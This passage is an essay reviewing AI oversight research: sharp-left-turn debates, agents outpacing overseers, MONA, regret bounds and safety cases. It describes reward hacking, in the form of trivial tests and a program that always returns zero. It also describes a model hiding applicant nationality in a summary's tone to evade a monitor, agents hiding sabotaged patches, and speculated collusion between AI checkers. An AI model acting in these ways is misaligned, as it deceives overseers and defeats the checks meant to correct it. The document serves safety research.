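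Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, proposes a more specific cause for the human jump. Most animals learn a lot during their lives and lose nearly all of it when they die, so only small genetic changes pass from one generation to the next. Human culture allowed learning to accumulate across generations. If a brain makes two updates a second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

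AI training doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, because developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training and deleting millions of small ones for each improvement. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in evolution, they would have to create an inner learner whose training ignored human aims, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He concludes that forecasts about AI should not draw on evolution.

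Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks this goes too far. He argues that if human abilities had risen steadily over millions of years, and if people mostly tried to maximise their descendants, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the opposite history must be at least weak evidence for concern. He also sees no reason why the inner learner would need a billions-fold advantage over the outer process, since it would only have to be better at the things that matter.

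He is right that the human case is some evidence. But it is a single case, and Pope's explanation gives good reason to think that much of the jump came from an obstacle AI developers don't face. One of Pope's readers asked why human societies accelerated again after farming began, when they had already been passing on culture for tens of thousands of years, and Pope's explanation doesn't answer that.

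Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that Pope concentrates on how ideas spread and neglects that progress also requires people to judge which ideas are sound and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. Programs can do something similar in Go or formal mathematics, where they can use the rules or a proof checker to test their ideas. People can also do it in fields that have no such checker.

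In early 2025, Byrnes didn't think any publicly available model combined all three abilities to a significant degree, mainly because a model's discoveries did not accumulate in a lasting way. An agent that did combine them could move far outside its training by discovering options no developer had considered, much as people did with contraception. This version of the argument depends on whether an agent can keep learning without its developers, not on whether evolution is a good model of AI training. Such an agent might make large gains between two updates of its weights.

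Pope allows for two kinds of fast gains. AI systems could speed up the research that produces better AI systems, or they could gather new data to train themselves in a field such as bioengineering. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, and points out that researchers can already experiment with early versions of each. Mowshowitz replies that both look a lot like humans teaching other humans, which is how Pope explains the human jump. He also thinks that relying on experiments with today's systems assumes their results will apply to much stronger ones, which is the point in dispute.

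### Accepting one claim without the others

Someone can expect a jump in capability and still think that safe behaviour will survive it. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) separate the question of whether an agent's capabilities generalize from the question of whether its goals do. *What is the "sharp left turn"?* similarly separates the claim that capabilities will spread to many domains, perhaps all at once, from the claim that earlier alignment techniques will fail when this happens. A catastrophe also requires that people fail to notice the change, or notice it but can't stop the agent in time.

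Pope accepts that capability could rise fast but expects most alignment techniques to keep working. He lists eight of them, including training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. He doesn't expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, although developers may need to adjust some settings. People could test this now by picking one technique and one advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

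He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, since a new kind of model may need new tools. This weakens the reassurance for amplification with regular inspections, because Hubinger's overseer would use such tools to look for deception. If an advance in capability came with a new design, the overseer might have to inspect the agent before anyone had built the right tools.

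Mowshowitz accepts that the techniques' success across existing models is mildly good news. But those models all had roughly similar capabilities, and the prediction is that the techniques will fail at much higher levels. Soares says in advance that language models answering moral questions well would not reassure him, because his argument implies that they will. He could change his mind if he had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can't yet say what those thresholds are.

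Soares admits that this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. This also makes his view hard to use in setting an update interval. His argument gives developers a reason to distrust a long run of good results, but he doesn't estimate how many training steps a sharp left turn would take or say what a developer would see just before one.

### When the overseer jumps too

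A jump in capability may not put the agent ahead of an amplified overseer for long, because the overseer includes copies of the agent. Suppose, in invented units, that the agent is at 12 and a person assisted by copies of it is at 15. A jump during training takes the agent to 17, which puts the overseer 2 units behind. The developer can then replace the old copies with copies of the improved agent. If the assisted person is still 3 units more capable than the agent alone, the new overseer is at 20.

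When a jump changes only the agent's ability, the danger lies mostly in the time before the developer rebuilds the overseer. The developer can hold the new version back until the new overseer is ready, but only after noticing the jump, which a fixed inspection schedule may miss.

Rebuilding helps much less if the jump also changed the agent's goals, because the copies that advise the new overseer would share the fault. In a follow-up to his first post, Soares raises this problem for a proposal in which developers train a second system alongside the agent to report what the agent knows, including whether it is considering deception. If the agent's concepts change quickly, the reporting system may no longer interpret them correctly. If it keeps up by making the same jump, developers need a reason to believe its reports are still accurate. Soares presents the proposal through an imaginary defender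 and warns that he may have misunderstood it, but the difficulty applies to any overseer that keeps up by changing with the agent.

He adds that the agent's new abilities might not come from training at all. Modern humans owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks, not to changes in their genes. An agent might similarly gain most of its new skill from what it has worked out for itself, and adjusting its weights might then not quickly undo the bad behaviour.

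Using several AI systems to check one another doesn't reassure Yudkowsky either, because he expects sufficiently capable ones to find ways to cooperate against people. For example, a system designing a new technology could hide something in its plans that benefits the system checking them and that human reviewers would not recognise. This claim is about systems far more capable than today's, but an amplified overseer is meant to supervise those systems too.

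Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a related point in an earlier exchange. Christiano expected that when an agent performed badly in new situations, developers could train it on those situations and carry on. He agreed that this fails if the agent's mistake is to dismantle the mechanism for correcting it, and he hoped to train models that never fail in that way. Such a model wouldn't need to match human wishes exactly, because it could be very cautious about anything irreversible and leave a wide margin for error. Yudkowsky expected the learned caution to have odd exceptions, which a powerful agent would find while searching for ways to achieve its goals.

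If the caution survives a jump, the developer has time to rebuild the overseer and correct whatever else went wrong. Checking that the caution has survived is harder, because the new overseer's advisers have been through the same jump. The developer could keep the old overseer, whose copies date from before the jump, to examine those advisers. In the example, the old overseer would be 2 units behind the agent and 5 behind the new overseer.

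## The view that the agent gets ahead while it is working

An agent that becomes more capable during a run can catch up with its overseer, no matter how often developers update the overseer. Christiano encountered a version of this problem in 2016 while working out what an approval-directed agent needs from its overseer. He began with an idealised case in which having a better-informed overseer is enough.

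### When knowing more is enough

In an idealized case, the agent and the overseer are both perfect Bayesian reasoners. They start with the same beliefs, update them perfectly on evidence and never run out of time to think. The agent chooses an action and the overseer rates it. If the overseer has all the agent's evidence and more, the agent can do no better than to choose the action it expects to be best.

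Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software patch is equally likely to be sound and worth 100 or faulty and worth 0. Sound patches pass a certain test 80% of the time, and faulty ones pass it 20% of the time. The agent sees its patch pass, so it is 80% sure that the patch is sound and expects it to be worth 80. The overseer sees this result and the result of a second, independent and equally reliable test. The agent thinks the patch has a 68% chance of passing the second test, which would raise the overseer's rating to about 94. Failing it would lower the rating to 50. The agent therefore expects an average rating of 0.68 × 94 + 0.32 × 50, or 80, which is the same as its own estimate.

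The same holds for any other patch the agent might submit, so aiming for a high rating is equivalent to aiming for a good patch. jessicat's general condition is that the overseer's rating must be an "efficient" estimate of the action's value relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict whether the rating will be too high or too low.

### Where the argument breaks

Real agents and overseers have limited time, and much of what they know comes from reasoning rather than new evidence. The agent searches through possible actions and arguments about them, then picks an action partly because of what it found. As in the Sudoku example, the overseer starts from the finished action and may never come across the argument that led the agent to choose it over thousands of others.

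Suppose an honest patch would be worth 60 and the overseer would rate it at 60. While working, the agent notices a rare kind of input that the usual tests don't cover. It writes a shortcut patch that looks worth 100 but fails so badly on the rare input that it is really worth 0. The overseer can test 30,000 kinds of input, three times as many as the agent could, but it doesn't know which kind to try. It rates the patch at 0 if it finds the fault and at 100 if it doesn't.

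| Kinds of input | Overseer's chance of finding the fault | Average rating of the faulty patch | Rating of the honest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60% | 40 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 70 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 97 | 60 |

The agent didn't need to search a million kinds of input, because it built the patch around the one it had already noticed. The calculation doesn't include the agent's own testing capacity. The result depends on how well hidden the fault is, and an agent that works for longer has more chances to come across a well-hidden one. The overseer could mark down every surprisingly good patch in case it contains a trick, but it would then also mark down honest patches that are that good.

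An overseer therefore needs to know everything the agent knows about the action it chose. This is a stronger requirement than greater overall ability, but it doesn't require understanding everything that goes on inside the agent. For the one-way function, jessicat mentions another possible remedy, rewarding the agent for generating its action in a provably random way so that it can't have picked the action for a hidden reason. But this doesn't seem to extend to very different problems, and most useful work is far from random.

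### Whether the overseer would learn the same things

In December 2022, Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, debated the problem with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (2022), Alfour describes an overseer that can judge plans up to one day ahead. The agent learns to avoid plans that would go wrong within a day. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous on that timescale, and the overseer approves it.

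Christiano wanted to know how the agent had learned to plan years ahead, because he expected that the overseer could learn it the same way. Alfour suggested that an agent might go online, read about techniques for learning, try ten of them and find that the tenth works. Christiano replied that the overseer would see the same searches and results.

Christiano had in mind a design in which the agent and the supervising model are two outputs of one network. Training rewards one output for proposing plans that people rate highly, and the other for answering questions about what the plans would do. A person talks to the supervising model before setting both rewards. If the agent proposes using a calculator, the supervising model can object before anyone has seen the answer, and once the answer arrives both can use it. The supervising model's answers are meant to be at least as accurate as the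 agent's own implicit beliefs. His main worry was that the agent might understand something about a plan that the supervising model failed to use in its answers.

Alfour was more worried about what happens outside the network. He expected agents to store information and do part of their thinking in notes, tools and other systems, until the network was only one component of something larger. The network's beliefs would then matter less, and tools for inspecting its internals would miss much of the thinking. An agent might also store information one way during training and find a better way after deployment, without its developers, or perhaps even the agent itself, noticing.

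Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that a model with a workspace as simple as pencil and paper can think in ways that the model alone can't, and that the combination could end up taking power from people without the model containing any representation of that fact. He also thought that training on human ratings, adversarial training and interpretability (the study of a model's internals) don't help much with this risk.

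Christiano and Alfour disagreed about how soon the problem would matter. Christiano compared the concern to people before the invention of writing worrying that writing would change human values. Those people would have had a long time to deal with the problem, and he thought AI systems would likewise be much better than people at handling it by the time it became severe. Alfour answered that AI systems learn and interact with the world far faster than people do. Christiano replied that the solutions would speed up too, so Alfour would have to show that the systems change faster than they improve at managing the change. They ran out of time before Alfour could try.

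Christiano is right that an agent's new methods aren't automatically out of the overseer's reach, but his answer depends on an arrangement that many real reviewers don't have. A reviewer who sees only a finished pull request hasn't seen the several hundred tests that the coding agent ran during the day, and a reviewer who receives the full log still needs time to read it. Christiano also argued earlier that two models with the same data can know different things if they have searched it for different purposes. That is a difficulty for his design, because the agent chose its action after a search that the supervising model didn't carry out.

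### Agents that aim at the rating

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an overseer would eventually lose to an agent that aimed to get a high rating, even if the overseer kept learning alongside it. His example is a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, she gets him to care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. In the other, he cares about working hard and behaving well.

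The two boys act alike while their mother is much cleverer than they are. As the first boy gets cleverer, he notices that her ratings rise for reasons she wouldn't endorse. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the gym teacher, and the boy starts to choose those plans. If he became superintelligent, he might find an argument so persuasive that she would give him any rating he liked. The second boy has no reason to look for such an argument, because her rating isn't what he wants.

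Turner connects this to the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the best-rated option to be overrated. Suppose every plan is equally good and the overseer's ratings contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the best-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2. An agent that thinks for longer can consider more plans, so the ratings of the plans it picks become less accurate even if neither the agent's weights nor the overseer's have changed. With errors like these, the overrating grows slowly as the number of plans increases. Turner is more concerned about rare plans that the overseer would badly misjudge, which a wide enough search will find.

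He doubts that it helps to make the evaluator more capable as the agent improves, as proponents of amplification hope to do. Even if judging a plan is normally easier than inventing one, he doesn't think this holds when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to exploit it. He suspects that a human-level evaluator couldn't withstand even a human-level agent whose only goal was a high score. He also points out that the problem is just as bad when the task is as simple as moving one strawberry, and takes this as a sign that the trouble comes from making agents aim for good evaluations. He proposes building agents that care about the goal itself, and doesn't object to using ratings during training to instil that goal.

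Rohin Shah replied that instilling a goal directly can go wrong too. The mother might end up with a boy who values difficult work for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A developer who wants an agent to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. If the agent became powerful, it might then fill the universe with quartz. Shah agreed that agents have an incentive to trick an evaluator, but he didn't think this settled which approach was safer. An evaluator also doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors.

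Turner answered that instilled values don't need to be perfect, just as people love their mothers without an exact definition of love. In Turner's view, an agent that wants diamonds will try to avoid mistakes about what counts as a diamond, while one that wants a high rating will look for the evaluator's mistakes. Shah thought Turner underestimated the danger of instilling the wrong values, since the agent would pursue those just as hard.

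Turner has identified a real difference between the two agents. If his remedy works, what an agent learns during a task is less dangerous, because the agent doesn't want to use that knowledge against its overseer. But someone still has to notice during training if the agent is learning to want pictures of diamonds instead of real ones. Shah said he would use amplification, debate and interpretability for this even if the aim was to instil a goal directly. Being more capable than the agent would then matter most to an overseer while the agent's values were forming, and somewhat less once it was working.

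### Sharing the agent's reasoning and observations

If the reviewer could read the coding agent's reasoning, it would see the thought about the rare input and know exactly what to test. This works only if the reasoning is legible and complete, and training can make it less so. Developers who penalise suspicious reasoning may teach the agent to express it in a form the overseer doesn't recognise.

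Sharing observations is easier, since a developer can record every file the agent opens and every result it receives. This solves the problem in Alfour's example of the ten techniques, because the overseer sees that nine failed and one worked. It doesn't help much with the faulty patch, where the overseer lacks an idea the agent had about inputs they could both see.

Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind have tried a different approach, which accepts that the overseer may not notice what the agent is doing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an agent only on what its overseer can foresee, so that the agent has no incentive to learn a long plan the overseer doesn't understand. In their post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they want agents whose long-term plans follow strategies people can predict, even if people can't tell when an agent behaves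 badly.

### How MONA works

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes how developers use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a finished task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. If an agent finds by trial and error that an odd first step leads to a high score ten steps later, training will make that step more likely, even if nobody understands why it works.

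Under MONA, each step earns only its own reward:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing the tests for a program.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually comes of it. This estimate is the approval.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the step according to the approval plus any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes its next step, and nothing that happens later changes the reward for the earlier one.

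For step i of a task with T steps, ordinary training maximises

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step, and developers may give later rewards less weight. MONA maximises

immediate reward at step i + approval at step i

A MONA agent can still make long plans, but the foresight that training rewards has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of the agent's incentives, that the agent gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards. It can still gain by influencing the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a step look better than it is. They call this single-step reward hacking, and MONA doesn't prevent it. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn the agent an undeserved high score that none would earn alone.

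### The coding and loan experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two language-model tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on one simulated grid. In each task, the agent could cheat over several steps. In the language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first step.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as an empty list for which the right answer is zero, and then a program that always returned zero. It scored high in training,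 but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent scored lower in training but did better on the separate tests. Both results held over ten repetitions.

It isn't obvious why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests as well, since those are correct too. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told Filan (2025) that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though nobody had asked it to. The researchers did not try a score that measured correctness alone. Lindner thinks such a scorer is a fair stand-in for a person, who would also find ten nearly identical tests a bit odd. The result still depends on the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest step, or on the model being unlikely to try the dishonest one.

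In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application without saying whether the applicant was English or Welsh, then decided whether to lend after reading only that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model that received ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it called her debt-to-income ratio "very low". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it stressed how little disposable income she had.

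The monitor almost never objected, but the hidden signal let the model score higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers switched applicants' nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the switch didn't affect its performance. The experiment also shows a weakness of relying on an agent's written reasoning, because the monitor saw every word the model wrote and still missed the signal.

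However, the monitor's penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

### How far ahead training can look

The third experiment used a simple simulated agent that pushes two boxes around a grid. It is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. It can earn a second point by first blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

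In this set-up, the researchers could vary how many moves ahead the agent was trained to optimize, from one (full MONA) to about 50 (the whole task). A simulated expert that never blocks the camera gave the approval, so the agent earned no extra approval for blocking it. With a good expert, the agent behaved well when it was trained to optimize only one move ahead, and it began to cheat once training covered enough moves to connect blocking the camera with the second point.

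The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer that makes mistakes. The agent had to be trained to look further ahead to do the task competently, but it began cheating at about the same distance as before, so the safe range narrowed. Filan reports Lindner's estimate that about 5 to 15 moves still worked with a noisy overseer, which was better than he had expected. But Lindner says random errors are fairly harmless because they rarely favour the same bad plan twice. An overseer with a consistent blind spot could be much worse.

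Looking further ahead doesn't always make an agent more capable, either. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent trained to look one step ahead chooses the first path, which is the right one. An agent trained to look two steps ahead chooses the second, because its first two rewards total 9 and those of the first path total −9. An agent trained to look three steps ahead chooses the first path again. Because of cases like this, Lindner and his colleagues found no set of assumptions they were happy with that would give MONA a strong theoretical guarantee.

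### When a better-informed overseer makes things worse

MONA depends on the overseer judging a step by whether it makes sense, without using the step's real results. When the researchers instead let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary, the agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

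The same thing can happen if the overseer gets help from a good forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer that asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will work out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Filan suggested that an overseer is safe if it doesn't foresee the high score, or if it foresees the score and understands how the agent will get it. The danger arises when the overseer can predict success but can't recognise the cheating behind it.

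Making an overseer more capable can make its approval less safe if its ability to predict results improves faster than its understanding of how they come about. Lindner thinks a person who simply thinks a plan through would rarely be in this position, but he agrees that a prediction market could be.

### What MONA gives up

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies as well as bad ones. In 2016, the program AlphaGo baffled top Go players with move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They say MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They don't recommend it for current systems, which they would rather monitor more, but see it as preparation for agents whose cheating people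 can no longer detect.

Training an agent on its overseer's approval may limit it less than move 37 suggests. Lindner says he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he could never have come up with it, so an agent trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. The MONA experiments don't show how large the limit is, because in the language-model tasks the measured reward was faulty and avoiding it improved the real results.

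Developers also have to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. An agent that would otherwise work for a day before anyone judged the result might instead stop after an hour to ask whether its approach is sensible.

Hourly approval limits how much the agent can gain between two judgements, but the agent keeps its notes from one hour to the next. By the twentieth hour, the overseer is judging a step that builds on nineteen hours of work. If it hasn't followed that work, it may see no point in a very good step, and the agent will learn not to take such steps. Under MONA, then, when an overseer falls behind, performance may suffer before safety does. MONA's protection is weaker against an agent that has spent those nineteen hours learning what its overseer finds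 convincing, because it could use that knowledge within a single step.

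## The view that a short lag can be tolerated

An overseer that falls behind can still be good enough if it catches up before the agent's mistakes do lasting harm. Suppose a coding agent learns to write patches that look better than they are, and its reviewer approves a hundred of them. The developer then builds a better reviewer, which recognises the trick and rates the patches again. After training on the new ratings, the agent stops using the trick. If the company can repair the bad patches, it loses only time and money because of the lag.

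In 2021, Christiano set out the conditions under which a short lag can be tolerated. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the agent's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is low-stakes only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If they try, retraining has to change their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

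When the stakes are low, developers can follow Christiano's suggestion to Yudkowsky and retrain the agent on new situations as it meets them.

### How large the loss can get

Christiano's target uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, assuming the agent behaves well afterwards.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the agent makes before the developer can retrain it on the results.
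- T is the total number of decisions.

He wants the agent's total loss, compared with an aligned model's, to grow no faster than ρk√T, apart from a constant factor. Here ρk is the most damage the agent can do before retraining, and the target is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

The table below ignores the constant and sets ρ to 1, so that T decisions can lose at most T units.

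| Decisions (T) | Latency (k) | Bound on the loss | Share of the total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 20% |
| 4,000,000 | 200 | 400,000 | 10% |

After 10,000 decisions the bound is useless, because the agent couldn't have lost more than 10,000 units. As a share of the maximum possible loss, the bound is k/√T, so a developer who doubles the latency needs four times as many decisions to reach the same share.

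These waits can be long. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day needs almost three years to make a million, and a latency of 100 decisions gives the developer less than two and a half hours to retrain it. If the agent speeds up tenfold and retraining takes as long as before, the latency k rises to 1,000. Reaching a 10% share then takes 100 million decisions, or about 27 years at the new speed.

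A critic raised a similar worry about amplification with Christiano, that human feedback might be far slower than AI thinking. Christiano agreed that an agent may need new training data whenever its work changes. He hoped that people would only have to answer very simple questions, or none at all, and thought this more likely than not if amplification works.

### The regret argument

Regret is the gap between how well things went and how well they would have gone with an aligned model making the decisions. Christiano splits it into a loss for each decision. Suppose perfect behaviour throughout would be worth 100. The agent's first decision loses 3, so the best it can still achieve is 97. The second loses nothing and the third loses 2, which leaves 95. The losses add up to 5, the difference between 100 and 95, because each is measured from the best result still achievable after the previous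 decision.

In symbols, the regret is the sum over all decisions of

Uₜ(y\*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)

where yₜ is what the agent did at step t, y\*ₜ is what the aligned model would have done, and Uₜ(y) is the expected value of doing y and behaving well from then on.

The developer trains the agent to make these costs small. If the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no false low points, then by a standard result about gradient descent the total is at most on the order of ρk√T. The total can keep growing, but the average cost per decision shrinks towards zero.

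The argument requires a good objective. Christiano first supposes that the developer can compute every Uₜ exactly, then concedes that this is impossible, since it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. He would accept an agent that performs as well as the aligned model according to the best estimate available at the time. But an overseer that has fallen behind must at least be able to recognise the agent's mistakes once it catches up. If the same patches fool both the old reviewer and the new one, retraining on the new reviewer's ratings will reinforce the behaviour that fooled them both.

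Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition either. Christiano replied that training's failure to find the best solution hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. One reader objected that a developer might do better without the AI system, in which case the right comparison would be with people doing the work themselves. Christiano thought the experiments he knew of were consistent with his view and said he would change his mind if others weren't.

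Even if the bound holds, a good record does not guarantee good decisions in the future. In the earlier discussion, the critic pointed out that an agent whose regret was 1,000 below its limit could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding it. Christiano agreed, and said that a developer who wanted a guaranteed good result would have to ask 1,001 times. That is acceptable only if 1,000 mistakes in a row are survivable.

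### If one decision can cost more

The formula treats ρ as constant, but an agent that grows more capable may be able to do more harm with each decision. Christiano doesn't work through this case, so what follows is an inference from his formula.

In the example of a million decisions with a latency of 100, the bound is a tenth of the million units at stake. If the agent becomes able to do 10 units of harm per decision, the bound rises to a million, the total the developer originally expected to put at risk. The damage the agent can do before the next retraining rises from 100 units to 1,000. To keep it at 100, the developer must cut the latency to 10 decisions before the agent improves.

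Strictly defined, ρ covers every output the agent could produce, including ones it isn't yet capable enough to find. A gain in capability therefore leaves ρ unchanged, but ρ may be enormous from the start for any agent that can send emails or run code. A developer is more likely to estimate ρ from what the current agent could do, and that estimate goes out of date when the agent improves, which can happen through retraining or through a day spent learning how a company's systems fit together.

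How much harm a decision does also depends on earlier decisions. If a company keeps ten copies of its data, deleting one does almost no harm. Deleting the last one destroys the data, although the command looks the same as the previous nine. An overseer that checks each deletion separately could badly underestimate ρ.

Developers can lower ρ by limiting what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only propose changes is much less dangerous than one that can install them. Christiano stressed that low stakes are a property of the problem the developer faces, so the assumption doesn't cover high stakes that the developer's own training method creates.

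### A safety case that tolerates errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. They worry that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Developers train the agent through debate, and the safety case then relies on the claims that its error rate won't rise above a limit ε during deployment and that the setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

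The first argument depends on continued training. Developers use debate to judge every action the agent takes, and they retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. The argument is simple, but Buhl and colleagues still want evidence that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model.

The second claim is limited to a setting where the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. A separate checking model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. The reset is meant to stop the agent from coordinating its actions across runs, but it also erases whatever the agent has learned and stored there, which limits how much capability it can gain from a run.

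Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a hostile agent had chosen it, and ask whether the agent could make enough of them in one run to sabotage the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.5%, and that sabotage requires 40 bad actions. The agent will make 10 errors on average, and if they are independent, the chance of at least 40 is well under one in a billion. If the agent improves until 10 bad actions are enough, the chance of making that many is about 54%, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

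One possible flaw the sketch lists is that retraining during deployment could make the agent more capable and give it access to more harmful actions. So although retraining holds down the error rate, it might make each error more dangerous. The sketch also assumes that the agent is not extremely superhuman and can't interfere with the resets or coordinate with its later copies.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for giving too little attention to managing risks throughout a system's life, which is a central purpose of safety cases in older safety-critical industries. The debate sketch does better than most because it includes a plan for training after deployment. But the developer would still need to re-estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires whenever the agent improved.

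Buhl and colleagues also extend Christiano's bound to allow for mistakes in the training signal. The bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the error rate that remains even when debate training works as intended. With a latency of 100 and an ε′ of 1%, and ignoring constants again, the bound is 11% of the total at stake after a million decisions and 2% after 100 million. It never falls below 1%, because retraining can't remove errors that the overseer keeps approving.

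They don't think the argument is strong with current techniques. Among other things, it requires evidence that the agent isn't holding back during training to avoid being corrected, and nobody yet knows how to get this evidence reliably.

### A guarantee that adjusts during use

Tolerating mistakes is easier if the agent always has a safe alternative. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this to prove a limit on how often an agent causes harm, without retraining it. Their method works as follows:

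1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One is always a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers, which may be weaker than the agent, score every proposal. An action's penalty is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.
3. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times its penalty, where λ is the level of caution.
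4. If the action causes harm, λ goes up. If not, λ goes down slightly.

The last step follows the rule

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Over n decisions, the average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is the level at which the default always wins. With a target of 5%, λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the second term is 11/n. The bound is therefore 15% after 110 decisions and 6% after 1,100.

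If news of harm arrives up to D decisions late, the 11 becomes 11 + D. This delay matters much less here than in Christiano's bound, where it multiplies a term that keeps growing. The system can stop causing harm without learning the right behaviour, because it can fall back on the default.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of work. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch in ten reviews, seeing only four randomly chosen files from the codebase in each. With a sabotage target of 5%, the system selected a sabotaged patch for 5.0% of the issues. It solved 14.3% of the issues, compared with 12.0% when always choosing the least thorough patch and 29.0% when always choosing the most thorough one.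 Keeping sabotage at 5% therefore gave up most of the benefit of the agent's extra work.

The guarantee still holds after some changes in the agent. Calibration of λ never stops, and the theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. In one test, the researchers raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% after 100 issues and lowered it again after 200. With a target of 5%, the rates in the three periods were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. With a majority vote that had an adjustable threshold, the rate rose to 18.2% in the middle period.

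But the agent in this test misbehaved more often without getting better at hiding it. The proof also treats the scoring rules of the agent and overseers as fixed. It should still hold for a changing agent if one finite λ̄ is high enough for every version. Suppose the agent improves until the overseers see only a tenth of the difference between its harmful patches and the default. λ̄ then rises from 3 to 30, and the 11 in the example becomes 101. If the overseers see no difference, no level of caution will block the patches, and the guarantee fails.

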